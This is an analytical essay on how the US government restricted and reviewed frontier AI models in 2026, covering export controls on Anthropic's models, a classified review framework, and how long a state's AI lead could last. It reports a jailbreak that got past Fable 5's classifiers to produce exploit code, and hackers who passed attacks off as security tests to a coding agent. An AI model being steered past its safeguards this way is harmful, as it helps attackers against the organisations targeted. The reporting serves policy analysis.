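In October 2026 Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force", a task force under the director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton. It will consult consumers, public interest groups, religious organisations, infrastructure operators and AI companies, according to the Associated Press' *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026). The task force may influence policy, but its job is to consult people rather than to train a model.

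Governments can only partly direct private AI laboratories, as a dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon showed early in 2026. The Pentagon wanted to use the company's models for any lawful purpose, while Anthropic wanted to rule out autonomous weapons and domestic mass surveillance. When they couldn't agree, the administration told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's models and labelled the company a supply-chain risk, which barred defence contractors from using the models in Pentagon work (Herrera and Nolan, 2026, in *The week that changed AI*). OpenAI signed a contract for classified systems a day later. Officials could punish one company and buy from another, but they had not made Anthropic accept their terms.

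### Proposals for a single national project

Some people expect or want the government to take over advanced AI development. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, predicted in the essay series *Situational Awareness* (2024) that the US government would be running a project to build superintelligence by 2027 or 2028. He expected the companies to join voluntarily rather than be seized, and to work with the government roughly as aircraft manufacturers work with the Pentagon. He thought the core researchers would move to a secure site. He argued mainly that a start-up cannot protect its model weights from Chinese spies or be trusted with a decisive military technology.

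In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, made a similar proposal its top recommendation. It asked Congress to fund a "Manhattan Project-like program" to build AI that matches or surpasses people in every kind of mental work. The government would give AI and data-centre companies long-term contracts and prioritise their equipment orders over those of other customers.

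A single project would have advantages. The government could concentrate scarce chips in one place and protect one set of weights instead of several. It could also more easily delay a dangerous model if no domestic rival was about to release one. Tom Davidson, Rose Hadshar and William MacAskill of the research group Forethought considered these arguments in *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) and tentatively opposed a merger. They worried most that it would give too much power to whoever controlled the project. They also thought a single project could make China race harder and would be a more attractive target for spies.

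### What the law would allow

The best-known legal power for such a project is the Defense Production Act, which Congress passed in 1950 during the Korean War and has to renew every few years. It lets the president make companies accept orders needed for national defence and fill them before any others. It also lets the government direct scarce materials, lend money to manufacturers, demand information about an industry, and allow competitors to cooperate in ways antitrust law would normally forbid. A national AI project could use these powers to get chips and electrical equipment quickly and to bring rival laboratories together.

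In 2023 President Biden used the act to make developers report their largest training runs and safety test results. Trump revoked that requirement in January 2025. In February 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said the Pentagon had threatened to use the act to make the company remove its limits on military use.

It is doubtful whether the act goes that far. It was designed to give government orders priority for things a company already makes, and its rules let a company refuse an order for something it does not supply. Anthropic could have argued that a model without its usual limits was a different product. The act also does not let the government take ownership of a company, because Congress let its seizure powers lapse in 1953. In 1952, the Supreme Court had ruled that President Truman could not take over the country's steel mills without authority from Congress.

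With a new law, the US government could force the owners of an AI laboratory to sell it to the state, but the Constitution would require the government to pay fair compensation. In May 2026 investors valued Anthropic at $965 billion, more than the Pentagon's annual budget had ever been. Export controls cost the government almost nothing by comparison.

### Control in steps, or in the open

This difference in cost is central to the argument for "soft nationalization", which Deric Cheng and Corin Katzke of the research group Convergence Analysis made in a 2024 essay of that name. They argued that a full takeover would be slow, expensive and legally risky, and that officials could get most of what they wanted through rules and informal pressure. As AI became more important to national security, the government would add controls one after another, such as testing, security requirements, limits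 on customers and a say in how companies are run. The companies might stay private throughout, so there would be no single point at which the government took over.

The alternative is an open project modelled on the Apollo Moon programme. Like the Manhattan Project, Apollo was a huge national effort that relied on contractors. But a civilian agency ran it, Congress debated its budget in public, and the law required the agency to share its findings as widely as practicable. An AI project like this would be easier for voters and courts to supervise than a secret one, could recruit foreign scientists, and would probably alarm other countries less. Companies could also use much of the research.

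The comparison with Apollo is imperfect because NASA could publish a great deal about the Saturn V rocket without giving anyone the means to launch one. AI research is easier to copy, and a model's weights are just files. An Apollo-style AI project would therefore still need to keep some things secret, and its managers would have to decide early which ones.

Events in 2026 fit the prediction of control in steps better than either kind of national project, although the largest step came suddenly.

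### The executive order of June 2, 2026

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Mythos, a model that could find unknown flaws in software and combine them into working attacks. The company gave the model to 12 organisations, and later to about 40 more American software companies, so that they could repair their systems before hackers had similar tools. Officials who had favoured leaving AI companies alone began looking for a way to see such models early.

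The result was Executive Order 14409, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). It gave agencies 60 days to create a classified test of models' hacking abilities, which the director of the NSA would use to decide which models counted as "covered frontier models". Agencies also had to design a voluntary framework through which developers could give the government access to those models for up to 30 days. The order counts those days back from the date on which a company plans to share the model with other trusted partners, not from the public release, as many reports say. The government's access could therefore begin well before the public launch. Lobbying had reportedly cut the period from 90 days, according to Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026).

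The order also stated that this part of it did not authorise a mandatory licence for developing or releasing a model. Ten days later, the Commerce Department required a licence for two models.

### The letter to Anthropic

On June 9, Anthropic released two versions of the same underlying model, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and was for selected organisations defending their systems, while Fable 5 was for the public. The Pentagon had similarly given the public a degraded GPS signal, but in this case a company chose who got the full version.

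Fable 5 relied partly on classifiers, smaller AI systems that check requests and answers and block those that could help a hacker. Anthropic set them to block many harmless requests as well, so someone who got slightly past them would probably reach only harmless material.

Researchers at Amazon, a large investor in Anthropic, found a jailbreak, a way of wording requests that gets past a model's safeguards. They used it to get Fable 5 to identify several software flaws and write code showing how to exploit one of them. On June 11, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the findings to White House officials during a call about something else, and they referred him to the Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent. The next day, officials told Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the models.

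Accounts of that day conflict. A source close to Anthropic told Herrera and Nolan that the company had no earlier warning and only 90 minutes to respond. But the Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets* reports that a White House official told Politico the administration had pleaded with the company for hours and turned to export controls only when that failed. Anthropic received a letter from the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, at 5:21 that evening. The company now needed a licence to give any foreign national, anywhere in the world, access to either model.

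The jailbreak probably triggered the letter without being its only cause. *The Washington Post* reported that the NSA had been pressing for emergency export controls before Fable 5 came out. Anthropic had given officials a list of 111 organisations that would get Mythos, then added about 50 more, including a South Korean telecommunications company that the administration suspected of links to China.

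### Why nobody could use the models

The letter applied only to foreigners, but under American export rules, giving controlled technology to a foreign national counts as an export even inside the United States. The restriction therefore covered Anthropic's own foreign employees. The letter took effect at once, and Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so by 10 p.m. it had disabled both models for everyone. Export controls on encryption had also ended up limiting what Americans could use at home.

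The government intended the rule to cut off access at home. Amodei rang Lutnick that night after realising that the models would have to go offline, and Lutnick replied that this was the goal, according to Axios' *How the world's top AI models were revived* (2026).

The legal basis was weak. The letter cited a power to control emerging technologies and another to stop exports that might reach foreign military intelligence services. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), a law firm's analysis, notes that the second power is tied to specific countries, such as China and Russia, whereas the letter covered every foreigner. The department had also advised companies since 2009 that letting someone use software over the internet is not an export if they never receive the software. Congress was considering a bill to extend export controls to remote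 access, which would have been unnecessary if the department already had that power.

An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the letter, but the government withdrew the controls so soon that a court had little time to decide the case. Officials had similarly relaxed the encryption rules before judges could rehear Daniel Bernstein's case.

The letter also did not go through the usual review. S&P Global (2026) reported that Jeffrey Kessler, who runs export controls at the Commerce Department, told a House committee in July that such letters do not need the agreement of the State, Defense and Energy departments. He denied that the decision rested on a phone call and said the government had assessed the risks itself.

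Anthropic argued that the jailbreak revealed nothing special. *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that less capable models, including Kimi K2.7 from a Chinese company, could find the same flaws, and that every model Anthropic tried could write the same demonstration code. This is the foreign availability argument that satellite and encryption companies had used, and more than 80 security specialists supported it in an open letter. The argument is convincing about what Amazon's researchers had found, but it doesn't rule out that someone could have pushed the jailbreak further. Anthropic did say that several groups had tested the safeguards for thousands of hours in total before the launch, and that no tester had found a way to unlock the model's hacking abilities in general.

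### Partial access and the delay of GPT-5.6

On June 26, two weeks after the first letter, Lutnick exempted certain trusted partners, their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign employees from the licence requirement for Mythos 5. More than 100 American companies and federal agencies regained access, according to Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*. The government could restore Mythos 5 before Fable 5, even though Mythos 5 was more dangerous, because Anthropic knew who every Mythos 5 user was, whereas almost anyone could sign up for Fable 5.

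That same day, OpenAI released its new model, GPT-5.6, to only about 20 companies after two White House offices asked it to limit the launch. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) describes the request as the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before releasing it. In *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol*, OpenAI agreed to a short delay but objected to making such a process permanent, arguing that it kept the best tools from people who needed them, including those defending computer systems. The administration approved a wide release on July 8.

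OpenAI received a request rather than an order, as Planet Labs did when the government asked it to withhold satellite images of the Iran war. OpenAI could technically have refused, but it had just seen what happened to Anthropic.

Lutnick withdrew the controls on both Anthropic models on June 30, and Fable 5 was back online worldwide the next day. The 19 or 20 days given in some accounts of the episode run until the models returned.

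### Why the government reversed itself

The official explanation is that Anthropic fixed the problem. It sent engineers to Washington and trained a new classifier that blocked Amazon's technique more than 99 percent of the time but interrupted harmless programming work more often. A US official told Axios that the NSA and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the Commerce Department's model-testing unit, had rejected the company's first changes and demanded more. The agency heads then approved the result one by one. The official had an obvious interest in making the process sound orderly, but Anthropic also described two weeks of technical work.

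But the fix gave the government less than it had reportedly wanted. Officials had insisted on safeguards that nobody could bypass, according to press accounts that Herrera and Nolan cite, and Anthropic said this was probably impossible for any model. The government eventually accepted a model that was still open to other jailbreaks, so it must have become willing to tolerate more risk or decided that it had gained enough in other ways.

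The government did gain commitments from Anthropic. Lutnick's letter of June 30 lists three: to look for and address security risks, to work with the government on standards for releasing models, and to report malicious activity. The company also promised early access to important new models, computing power for government tests, and staff to work on government priorities. Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026), another law firm's analysis, points out that Lutnick reserved the right to restore the controls if Anthropic broke its commitments or circumstances changed. The letter did not define what would count as a breach or a change in circumstances.

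Company lobbying alone is a weaker explanation. Amodei spent the first weekend calling officials without success, and talks in Washington reached an impasse on June 16. Other companies had reason to fear the precedent, but there is little evidence that they persuaded officials to reverse it, and OpenAI was busy negotiating over its own model.

The controls also harmed customers and allies. Anthropic had offered the European Union access to Mythos in early June after weeks of negotiation, but the EU lost it within days. Dean Ball, a former AI adviser to Trump, said in Axios' *Trump's AI export strategy runs into Trump's export controls* (2026) that the episode had defeated the purpose of the administration's programme to sell American AI abroad. Allied leaders called for cooperation on safety standards at a summit of the G7, a group of rich democracies. These complaints may have hastened the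 return of Fable 5, which foreigners could use again on July 1. They evidently did less to restore access to Mythos 5. The partners approved on June 26 were all American, and Anthropic was still negotiating access for the others when the controls ended.

Political bargaining fits the timing better. Amodei met Trump at the G7 summit on June 17, the day after the talks stalled, and Trump later said he no longer saw Anthropic as a threat to national security, according to The Next Web's *Trump says he no longer views Anthropic as a national security threat*. Reports of a deal appeared by June 18. Anthropic had a strong motive to settle because it was preparing to sell shares to the public, and investors would worry about a company whose best products could suddenly become unavailable. In Axios' *Lutnick* (2026), Lutnick explained the improved relationship in September by saying, "They've done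 what we asked."

Bargaining probably made a settlement possible, and the new classifier gave the agencies a defensible reason to approve it. The evidence comes largely from unnamed officials and company sources, so it can't show whether either would have been enough alone.

### The unpublished framework

The executive order had set a deadline of August 1 for the voluntary framework. On August 3 the White House announced that the framework was finished, and the next day officials showed it to representatives of more than ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and Microsoft. The officials said they would not publish it. It was still unpublished in mid-October (Conner, 2026, *The Many Open Questions*).

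Most of what outsiders know about the framework comes from people who attended the meeting. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reports that it covers closed models that have state-of-the-art abilities and pose national security risks, but does not clearly define "state-of-the-art". The score at which a model qualifies is classified. Open-weight models, which anyone can download, are exempt, although officials told companies they were considering including them (Mitchell (2026), in *SCOOP*). Semafor reports that some in the industry worried that companies outside the meeting would not volunteer for a review they knew almost nothing about.

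The public has also lost one of its few official sources on what the models can do. Officials told the Center for AI Standards and Innovation to stop publishing its model reviews while they put the executive order into effect, according to a *Wall Street Journal* report summarised by Gizmodo.

In late September, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a separate commitment with the White House to adopt internal controls and independent audits. The commitment is morally but not legally binding (Duball, *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*).

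### Is it licensing?

The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* makes the fullest case that the framework is voluntary only in name. Officials now set the standard for a new model, help choose who gets it first and tell the company when it may go on sale, though no single step created a licence requirement. The center is a left-leaning think tank that strongly opposes Trump, but critics on the right agree. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, which favours free markets, also called it "de facto licensing". Kessler gave these critics some support when a congressman asked how the government could make the next company cooperate. He replied that companies now knew the government had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models".

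The framework is still formally optional. The Congressional Research Service warns that the framework could miss important models if a major developer declines to take part or if officials define the covered models too narrowly. A small company with no government contracts or share sale to protect might decline.

"Licensing" fairly describes how the system affects the few American companies with the best closed models, but the word makes the system sound better than it is in one respect. A company that applies for an ordinary licence can usually read the criteria, get a decision by a certain date and appeal if it loses. The Atlantic Council wants to add such protections by having the government publish its criteria, send Congress written findings within 48 hours of suspending a model, and let emergency orders expire after 30 days unless it has new evidence. Anthropic had also said in June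 that the government should be able to block unsafe models, but through a fair and transparent process set out in law.

Whatever its legal status, the framework lets officials influence when a company releases a model but does not give them possession of it. Chatham House points out that holding back a finished model does not slow the development of better ones. The June controls left the weights of Mythos 5 and Fable 5 with Anthropic and did not stop its American staff from using those models or training the next ones.

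## Would budgets, companies and allies push a government to release its AI?

A government that kept an advanced AI to itself would forgo a great deal of money and alarm its allies, so it would face strong pressure to share it. But it could relieve most of that pressure by offering access over the internet while keeping the weights in its own data centres. It could then choose its users and cut them off later. That kind of control was harder with GPS, whose signal anyone with a receiver could pick up, and with encryption software, which ran on the customer's own computer.

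### What a restricted AI would cost

In *Sovereign by necessity?*, Woodward and Rogoyski (2026) of the University of Surrey put the cost of a training programme for one of 2026's best models in the hundreds of millions of dollars, and cite projections of $1 billion to $3 billion for late 2027. Some of their figures come from a consultancy. A cluster of 100,000 AI chips costs $3 billion to $5 billion, and a data centre that draws a gigawatt of power costs nearly $40 billion.

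A rich state could afford to keep an advanced AI for its own use. AI companies spend much more than it would need to, partly because they serve so many customers. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* that Anthropic's operating expenses reached $17.5 billion in three months and that it had committed to about $895 billion of spending, mostly on computing. A government that ran a model only for its own staff would need far fewer chips.

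The lost revenue could be larger than the cost. Anthropic took in $17 billion that quarter and OpenAI $10 billion, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (2026). At that rate, the two would take in $108 billion a year. Restricting one model would put only part of this at risk, since companies could keep selling older ones. Anthropic told customers in June that they could still use all its other models (*Statement on the US government directive to suspend access*, 2026), and its revenue grew by about 144 percent in the quarter that included most of the shutdown. A year-long restriction would do more damage because customers would have time to change suppliers.

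Selling AI also doesn't make much money yet. *OpenAI Is Sustaining Enormous Losses* (Landymore, 2026) reports that Anthropic had an operating loss of $567 million in the third quarter and that OpenAI lost more than $10.9 billion. A finance ministry that sold access to a state-built model might collect billions and still lose money.

Release could lower the government's own costs, as civilian demand did for GPS receivers, but only up to a point. Suppose a model costs $2 billion to train and $1 in computing for each task. If only the government uses it, for 100 million tasks, each task costs $21. If private customers add 1.9 billion tasks and pay their share of the training, the cost per task falls to $2. More customers can't push it below $1, whereas an extra GPS user costs the satellites' operator nothing. Extra AI users also compete with the government for scarce chips. Anthropic blamed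 its loss mainly on computing power it had bought under short-term contracts, which cost significantly more than its long-term supply.

A government that uses a classified version of a commercial model already gets this saving, because private investors paid for the training. Cost is therefore a good reason to leave commercial models on the market, but a weaker reason to release a model that the state has already paid to build.

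### What AI companies asked for in 2026

OpenAI, Anthropic and the chipmaker Nvidia spent about $7.5 million on federal lobbying in the third quarter of 2026, 61 percent more than a year earlier, according to POGO's *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists*. Gold (2026) reports in *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust* that Meta alone spent $5.9 million, the most of any large technology company. The companies wanted to limit regulation and influence the rules on data centres and the control of advanced models, according to *KI-gigantene pøser ut penger på lobbyvirksomhet*, digi.no's Norwegian summary of a *Financial Times* report.

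They spent far more on elections. Campaign Legal Center, a group that wants stricter limits on political money, found in *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (2026) that AI companies, executives and investors had given over $180 million to political groups before November's congressional elections. Much of it went to super PACs, which can spend unlimited sums on elections if they do not coordinate with candidates.

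The largest network of these groups, Leading the Future, wants light regulation and national AI rules that override state laws. Its biggest donors include OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz. Anthropic backs a rival network, Public First, which wants stronger safeguards.

The spending achieved little. AI super PACs spent $79 million on 68 congressional seats, and most of the Republicans they backed in close races lost (Stan (2026), in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*). In one New York primary, the two networks spent $21.3 million supporting or opposing Alex Bores, who had co-written a state AI law (Sledge (2026), in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*). Bores lost, but the winner had also campaigned on AI safety. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

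The companies behind these campaigns wanted to sell their own models under rules that suited them, and none of the campaigns sought the release of a government-held AI. If a government took over or restricted a company's model, the company would probably lobby much harder. It could afford to, since Anthropic and OpenAI earn $7.5 million in well under an hour. Worried investors would also back it. Anthropic warned in its share prospectus that controls like those of June could return and that its disputes with the government could cost it significant revenue, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic warns govt actions could hurt revenue, customer relationships* (2026).

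If the state had built the model itself, companies might prefer it to stay secret, because releasing it would give them a new competitor. Or they might lobby for a licence to the useful parts. The companies also disagree about openness in general. In July 2026 Microsoft, Nvidia, Meta and others published a defence of open-weight models, while OpenAI and Anthropic were arguing against Chinese open-weight models in Washington, according to Woodward and Rogoyski.

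### Companies with one customer

Defence contractors have even less reason to seek release. A maker of stealth aircraft has no civilian market. The government pays for development, and secrecy keeps out competitors. If officials paid a company well enough to build AI only for them, the company might not seek release either.

Paying today's leading AI companies not to sell to the public would be expensive, because businesses and consumers already buy their products. The government would have to pay Anthropic $68 billion a year to replace all of its sales at the third-quarter rate. A new contractor that had never sold to the public would be much cheaper to satisfy, though it would have to catch up with the leaders first.

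Even an established contractor can change its mind about secrecy. Lockheed, for example, asked to sell sharp satellite images when defence orders shrank. Contractors are likely to accept secrecy as long as the government pays them more than the open market would.

### Doctors, scientists and network defenders

The people who protect computer networks have the most urgent claim to a restricted AI. When OpenAI limited the release of GPT-5.6 in June, it argued that keeping advanced tools from users, developers and defenders left critical infrastructure more vulnerable, according to NBC Palm Springs' *White House Requests OpenAI Restrict Release of New GPT 5.6 Model*. OpenAI wanted to sell the model, but there is evidence for its argument. In July 2025 a Google AI system found a critical flaw in SQLite, a widely used database program, that only attackers had known about. This allowed developers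 to fix the flaw before anyone exploited it.

Woodward and Rogoyski, who describe that case, also caution that most successful intrusions still exploit basic failings such as unpatched software and default passwords, and that many defensive tasks don't need the best model. The GPT-5.6 delay lasted less than two weeks, so it probably didn't leave many defenders much worse off. A year's delay, while attackers' tools kept improving, would be more serious.

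But defenders could use the model without a public release. A government could give it to power companies, hospitals and software makers first, as Anthropic did with Mythos. Small organisations would probably wait longest, although they often have old systems and few security staff.

Medical and scientific researchers would also have a good claim to access, but they have rarely had much political power. Scientists who wanted all of the Navy's Geosat data, for example, had to wait until a European satellite made the secrecy pointless. A government could meet much of their demand without releasing its AI. A health agency could use the model to suggest new drugs and publish the results, while the weights stayed on a classified network. Other scientists could test the drugs but could not check how the model had chosen them or use it for their own questions.

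The wider public may not demand release. Americans already have capable commercial models, and many resent the industry that makes them. In a Gallup poll that Campaign Legal Center cites, 70 percent opposed building AI data centres in their area. In November 2026, voters rejected data centres in 40 of 41 local and state ballot measures, according to Stan. This opposition suggests that few politicians would win votes by demanding that the government release a more powerful model, though it doesn't show that voters support secret AI.

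### Exclusive possession and concentrated power

Another argument for sharing is that nobody should have sole control of such a powerful tool. This was Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill's main objection to a single national AI project. *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* (Bostrom, 2025) cites the Manhattan Project as a warning. Only a handful of congressional leaders knew it existed, and Harry Truman, then vice president, did not learn about it until President Roosevelt died. An advanced AI could help a leader seize power more than a bomb could, because it could do the work of the analysts, police and soldiers whose cooperation the leader would otherwise need.

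Bostrom, a philosopher, proposes that private companies develop advanced AI and sell shares worldwide, even to rival governments. The host country would regulate the companies but promise not to nationalise them. Shareholders would have a financial reason to defend the arrangement.

To compare this with a national project, Bostrom uses the Gini coefficient, which measures inequality from 0, when everyone has the same amount, to 1, when one person has everything. Americans make up 4.2 percent of the world's population. If they shared all the benefits of a national project equally among themselves, the coefficient would be 1 minus 0.042, or about 0.96. Bostrom estimates a coefficient of 0.90 to 0.92 for global share ownership, so share ownership is also very unequal, but slightly less so.

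The comparison is more informative about money than about control. In one version of the proposal, anyone can buy shares with one vote each, while founders may hold shares with 1,000 votes each. Shareholders also would not be entitled to use the model. Even so, the proposal would make it harder for one government to monopolise the technology, and it would not require giving everyone the weights.

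That matters because wide release carries its own dangers. Anthropic said that in September 2025 it detected Chinese state-sponsored hackers using its coding agent against about 30 organisations. Woodward and Rogoyski write that the hackers presented the attacks to the model as defensive security tests and had it do an estimated 80 to 90 percent of the tactical work. This account comes from Anthropic, and nobody has independently verified how far the campaign succeeded. The hackers were using a commercial service, so Anthropic could watch for abuse and close their accounts. If they had obtained the model's weights, they could have trained away the safeguards and worked unobserved.

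Oversight by courts, legislators and independent inspectors would limit a government's power without these dangers, provided they knew the AI existed. The argument about concentrated power is a weak pressure for release because the officials who would have to act on it gain the most from ignoring it. If they kept the project secret, hardly anyone else could object.

### Allies who could lose access

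When Anthropic switched off its two models in June 2026, businesses and government users in allied countries lost access without warning and usually without a right to compensation. Woodward and Rogoyski argue that this made a theoretical danger real. If a country relies on a foreign model to protect its power grid or banks, another government can remove part of that country's defences overnight, while attackers keep using whatever they can get. France's president warned that European governments could not build on models that might be switched off.

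They compare the situation to GPS. The United States could deny other countries the signal in a crisis, and friendship and promises didn't fully reassure their governments, so Europe built Galileo and China built BeiDou. They think assurances about AI would be even harder to believe, because private companies own the models and have obligations to shareholders and creditors as well as to their home government.

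But few countries could build an equivalent AI. The United States and China control about 90 percent of the computing power used to develop and run the best models. Britain's public supercomputer Isambard-AI draws about 5 megawatts, and a cluster for training a leading model draws 25 to 35 times as much. The European Union plans several "gigafactories" with about 100,000 chips each, while one American site, Colossus 2, has about 550,000. About 70 percent of the national AI projects in one index involve a foreign partner, usually an American one, so many of these countries remain dependent on others, though in a different way.

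Woodward and Rogoyski therefore recommend cheaper protection. A government can keep copies of open-weight models and run them on its own machines, which would cost tens to low hundreds of millions of dollars. It can also buy from several suppliers and pool computing power with its neighbours. Europe had to launch satellites before it could stop relying on GPS, whereas a ministry can download an open-weight model as soon as someone publishes it. But the ministry still needs the hardware to run it, and the developer of Kimi K3, a large Chinese open-weight model, recommends linking at least 64 specialised chips.

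Every country that takes these steps becomes a less dependable customer for American companies, and Washington loses some influence over it. That gives the US government a reason to reassure its allies, but it can do that without releasing its AI. Woodward and Rogoyski want published criteria for restrictions, consultation beforehand and exemptions for allies. Washington can also attach conditions to access, as it did when the United Arab Emirates accepted limits on its technological cooperation with China as part of a deal for American chips and a huge data centre.

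This pressure is also strongest when allies already use the model. If a government-held AI had never been on sale, no ally or foreign company would be asking to get it back. Allies might still build their own out of fear if they found out about it.

### A weaker version for the public

A government could compromise by selling the public a degraded version and keeping the full one for itself. This would bring in revenue, give scientists something useful and avoid cutting allies off completely. GPS and export-grade encryption suggest that such compromises don't last, but it matters how the government weakens the model.

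A government could release the same model with extra safeguards, which was roughly the difference between Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The dangerous abilities would still be in the weights, and a user may reach them with a jailbreak. The owner can watch for jailbreaks and block them as they appear, but only while the model stays on the owner's computers. Once the weights are public, the owner has almost no way to enforce the restriction.

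A smaller or older model is safer to release, because it lacks some of the abilities altogether. Users could still make up part of the difference. Grogan (2026) points out in *The End of the Foundation Model Era* that a smaller model can outperform a larger one on some problems if it has more computing time to reason, and that developers can combine models with search tools and other software. Civilians corrected the degraded GPS signal in a similar way, but extra computing might not close the gap with a much better model.

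The larger difficulty is that a fixed limit soon becomes obsolete. Better methods halve the computing power needed for a given level of performance about every eight months, according to Woodward and Rogoyski. After two years, a rival would need only an eighth as much computing power to match the public version, even without better chips. The 56-bit limit on encryption exports became obsolete in the same way.

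A weaker version could therefore last if officials kept improving it, perhaps by releasing each model once they had a better one. They would have to accept that the public would eventually get almost everything. They would also have to resist raising the limit whenever a rival came close, because doing so would give up the advantage they were trying to keep.

### Do states always take strategic technology back?

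Grogan takes the opposing view that these pressures matter much less than the state's determination to control anything that affects its power. He argues that governments have brought every dual-use technology of this importance under their authority and are now doing the same with AI. Writing in March 2026, soon after the Pentagon labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk, he took that dispute as a sign that officials would no longer let companies decide how national security agencies could use AI. He expects a permanent split between commercial AI and a classified branch with its own data, rules and abilities, which the public could not see or measure.

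Several events since then support him. The June controls and the reviews that followed gave officials a say in when companies release new models. Planet Labs also withheld satellite images in 2026, which shows that a state can let a market grow and still keep the ability to interrupt it.

Encryption is a counterexample to the claim that this always happens, because American officials tried to regain control over it and largely failed. The government also left the internet's backbone to private companies. Grogan also underestimated the companies' bargaining power. He argued that free open-weight models had destroyed the advantage of firms like Anthropic, but Anthropic's revenue was 12 times higher in the third quarter of 2026 than a year earlier.

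His prediction of a separate classified branch is more convincing, because states have usually kept some capabilities for themselves. The US military has its own GPS signals, computer networks and spy satellites, and the NSA found covert ways around the encryption it could not restrict. In each case, the state's own capability existed alongside a commercial market and often used the same technology.

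Nuclear energy is the best example of a government monopoly, but even there Congress could let companies own reactors while keeping bomb material restricted. The safe and dangerous uses of AI cannot be separated as cleanly, because a model that is good at repairing software is usually also good at finding ways to break into it.

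## How long could others be kept from building or stealing an equivalent AI?

A government that resisted every demand to release its AI would still lose its monopoly once someone else built or stole an equivalent. In late 2026, the best open-weight models were about three months behind the best public closed models overall, and six to seven months behind in hacking. If those gaps held, a state project six months ahead of the best public model would stay ahead of open-weight models for about nine to 13 months. Theft could end the monopoly sooner, and a chip shortage among rivals could prolong it.

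### How far open-weight models trail closed ones

Open-weight models are a useful measure of independent development because once one matches a secret model, anyone can have an equivalent. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026), machine-learning researcher Raschka compares models by their combined score on a set of tests. He counts back from the day a model's weights became public to the first day a publicly available closed model had scored as well.

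The Chinese company Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on November 4, 2026, 64 days after Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 reached the same score. This gap grows daily until a better open-weight model appears, and none had by December 3, when the gap was 93 days. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

The figure for hacking comes from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress and combines many cybersecurity tests into one scale. In October 2026, the best open-weight model on that scale was GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Z.ai, which scored 160. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 had scored 157 in March and GPT-5.5 162 in April, so GLM-5.3 was six to seven months behind. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, warn that some scores are based on only a few tests.

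Other estimates vary with the tests. Epoch AI found an average gap of four months on its general scale in the first part of 2026. Britain's AI Security Institute measured a gap of four to seven months in hacking, down from six to ten through most of 2025 (AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*). *How far behind are open models?* analyzed 17 tests and found a gap of four to six months on tests with public questions and eight to ten on those with private questions. Developers can train on public questions, deliberately or by accident, so the private tests are probably more reliable and the three-month figure may understate the gap.

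Models with similar overall scores can also differ greatly on the hardest tasks. In July 2026, British and American government testers gave Kimi K3, an earlier Moonshot model, 41 known flaws in a web browser's code. It never exploited one to run code of its choosing, the most serious kind of attack, while the most capable closed models did so with about 20 of the 41, according to Woodward and Rogoyski.

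### Estimating how long a secret would last

If a state finished a model six months ahead of the best public closed model, a company would match it after six months. If open-weight models trail public closed models by three months, anyone could download an equivalent after nine months. Open-weight models trail by six to seven months in hacking, so it would take 12 to 13 months before anyone could download a model that matched the state's at hacking.

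This calculation assumes that AI companies keep improving and releasing models at their current pace, that someone keeps publishing weights, and that nobody steals the state's model. The period starts when the state finishes the model, so three months of safety testing would leave only six months of exclusive use. Companies also have unreleased models, so a state six months ahead of the public models might be level with the best private ones.

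The state could slow its nearest competitors by taking over domestic computing power. About 72 percent of the world's AI computing power since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10 percent to China, according to Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*. If Washington took over the American share, foreign developers would keep their own chips but would no longer have new American models to learn from. At their current pace, they would catch up in nine months. If losing those models halved their pace, they would need 18 months.

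The state's lead could also grow if the AI sped up the state's own research. Suppose it doubled the state's pace while everyone else's stayed the same. Over nine months, the state would make 18 months' worth of progress at today's rate, and outsiders would make nine. Outsiders would by then have matched the state's original model, but they would need another 18 months to match its newest, twice as long as the original took.

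| Change in pace | Time to match the state's current model | Time to match the model it has nine months later |
|---|---|---|
| None | 9 months | 9 months |
| Outsiders slow to half speed | 18 months | 27 months |
| Only the state doubles its speed | 9 months | 18 months |
| Everyone doubles their speed | 4.5 months | 4.5 months |

AI companies also use their own models for research, so it is at least as plausible that everyone would speed up as that only the state would. If everyone did, secrets would lose their value sooner.

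### A restricted model that others soon approached

Mythos Preview, the hacking model that Anthropic gave only to selected organisations in April 2026, is a partial check on these estimates. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (2026), by Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues at Anthropic, reports that about five months later the open-weight model GLM-5.3 could build complete attacks without human help. GLM-5.3 still scored slightly below Mythos Preview's 165 on Epoch's scale.

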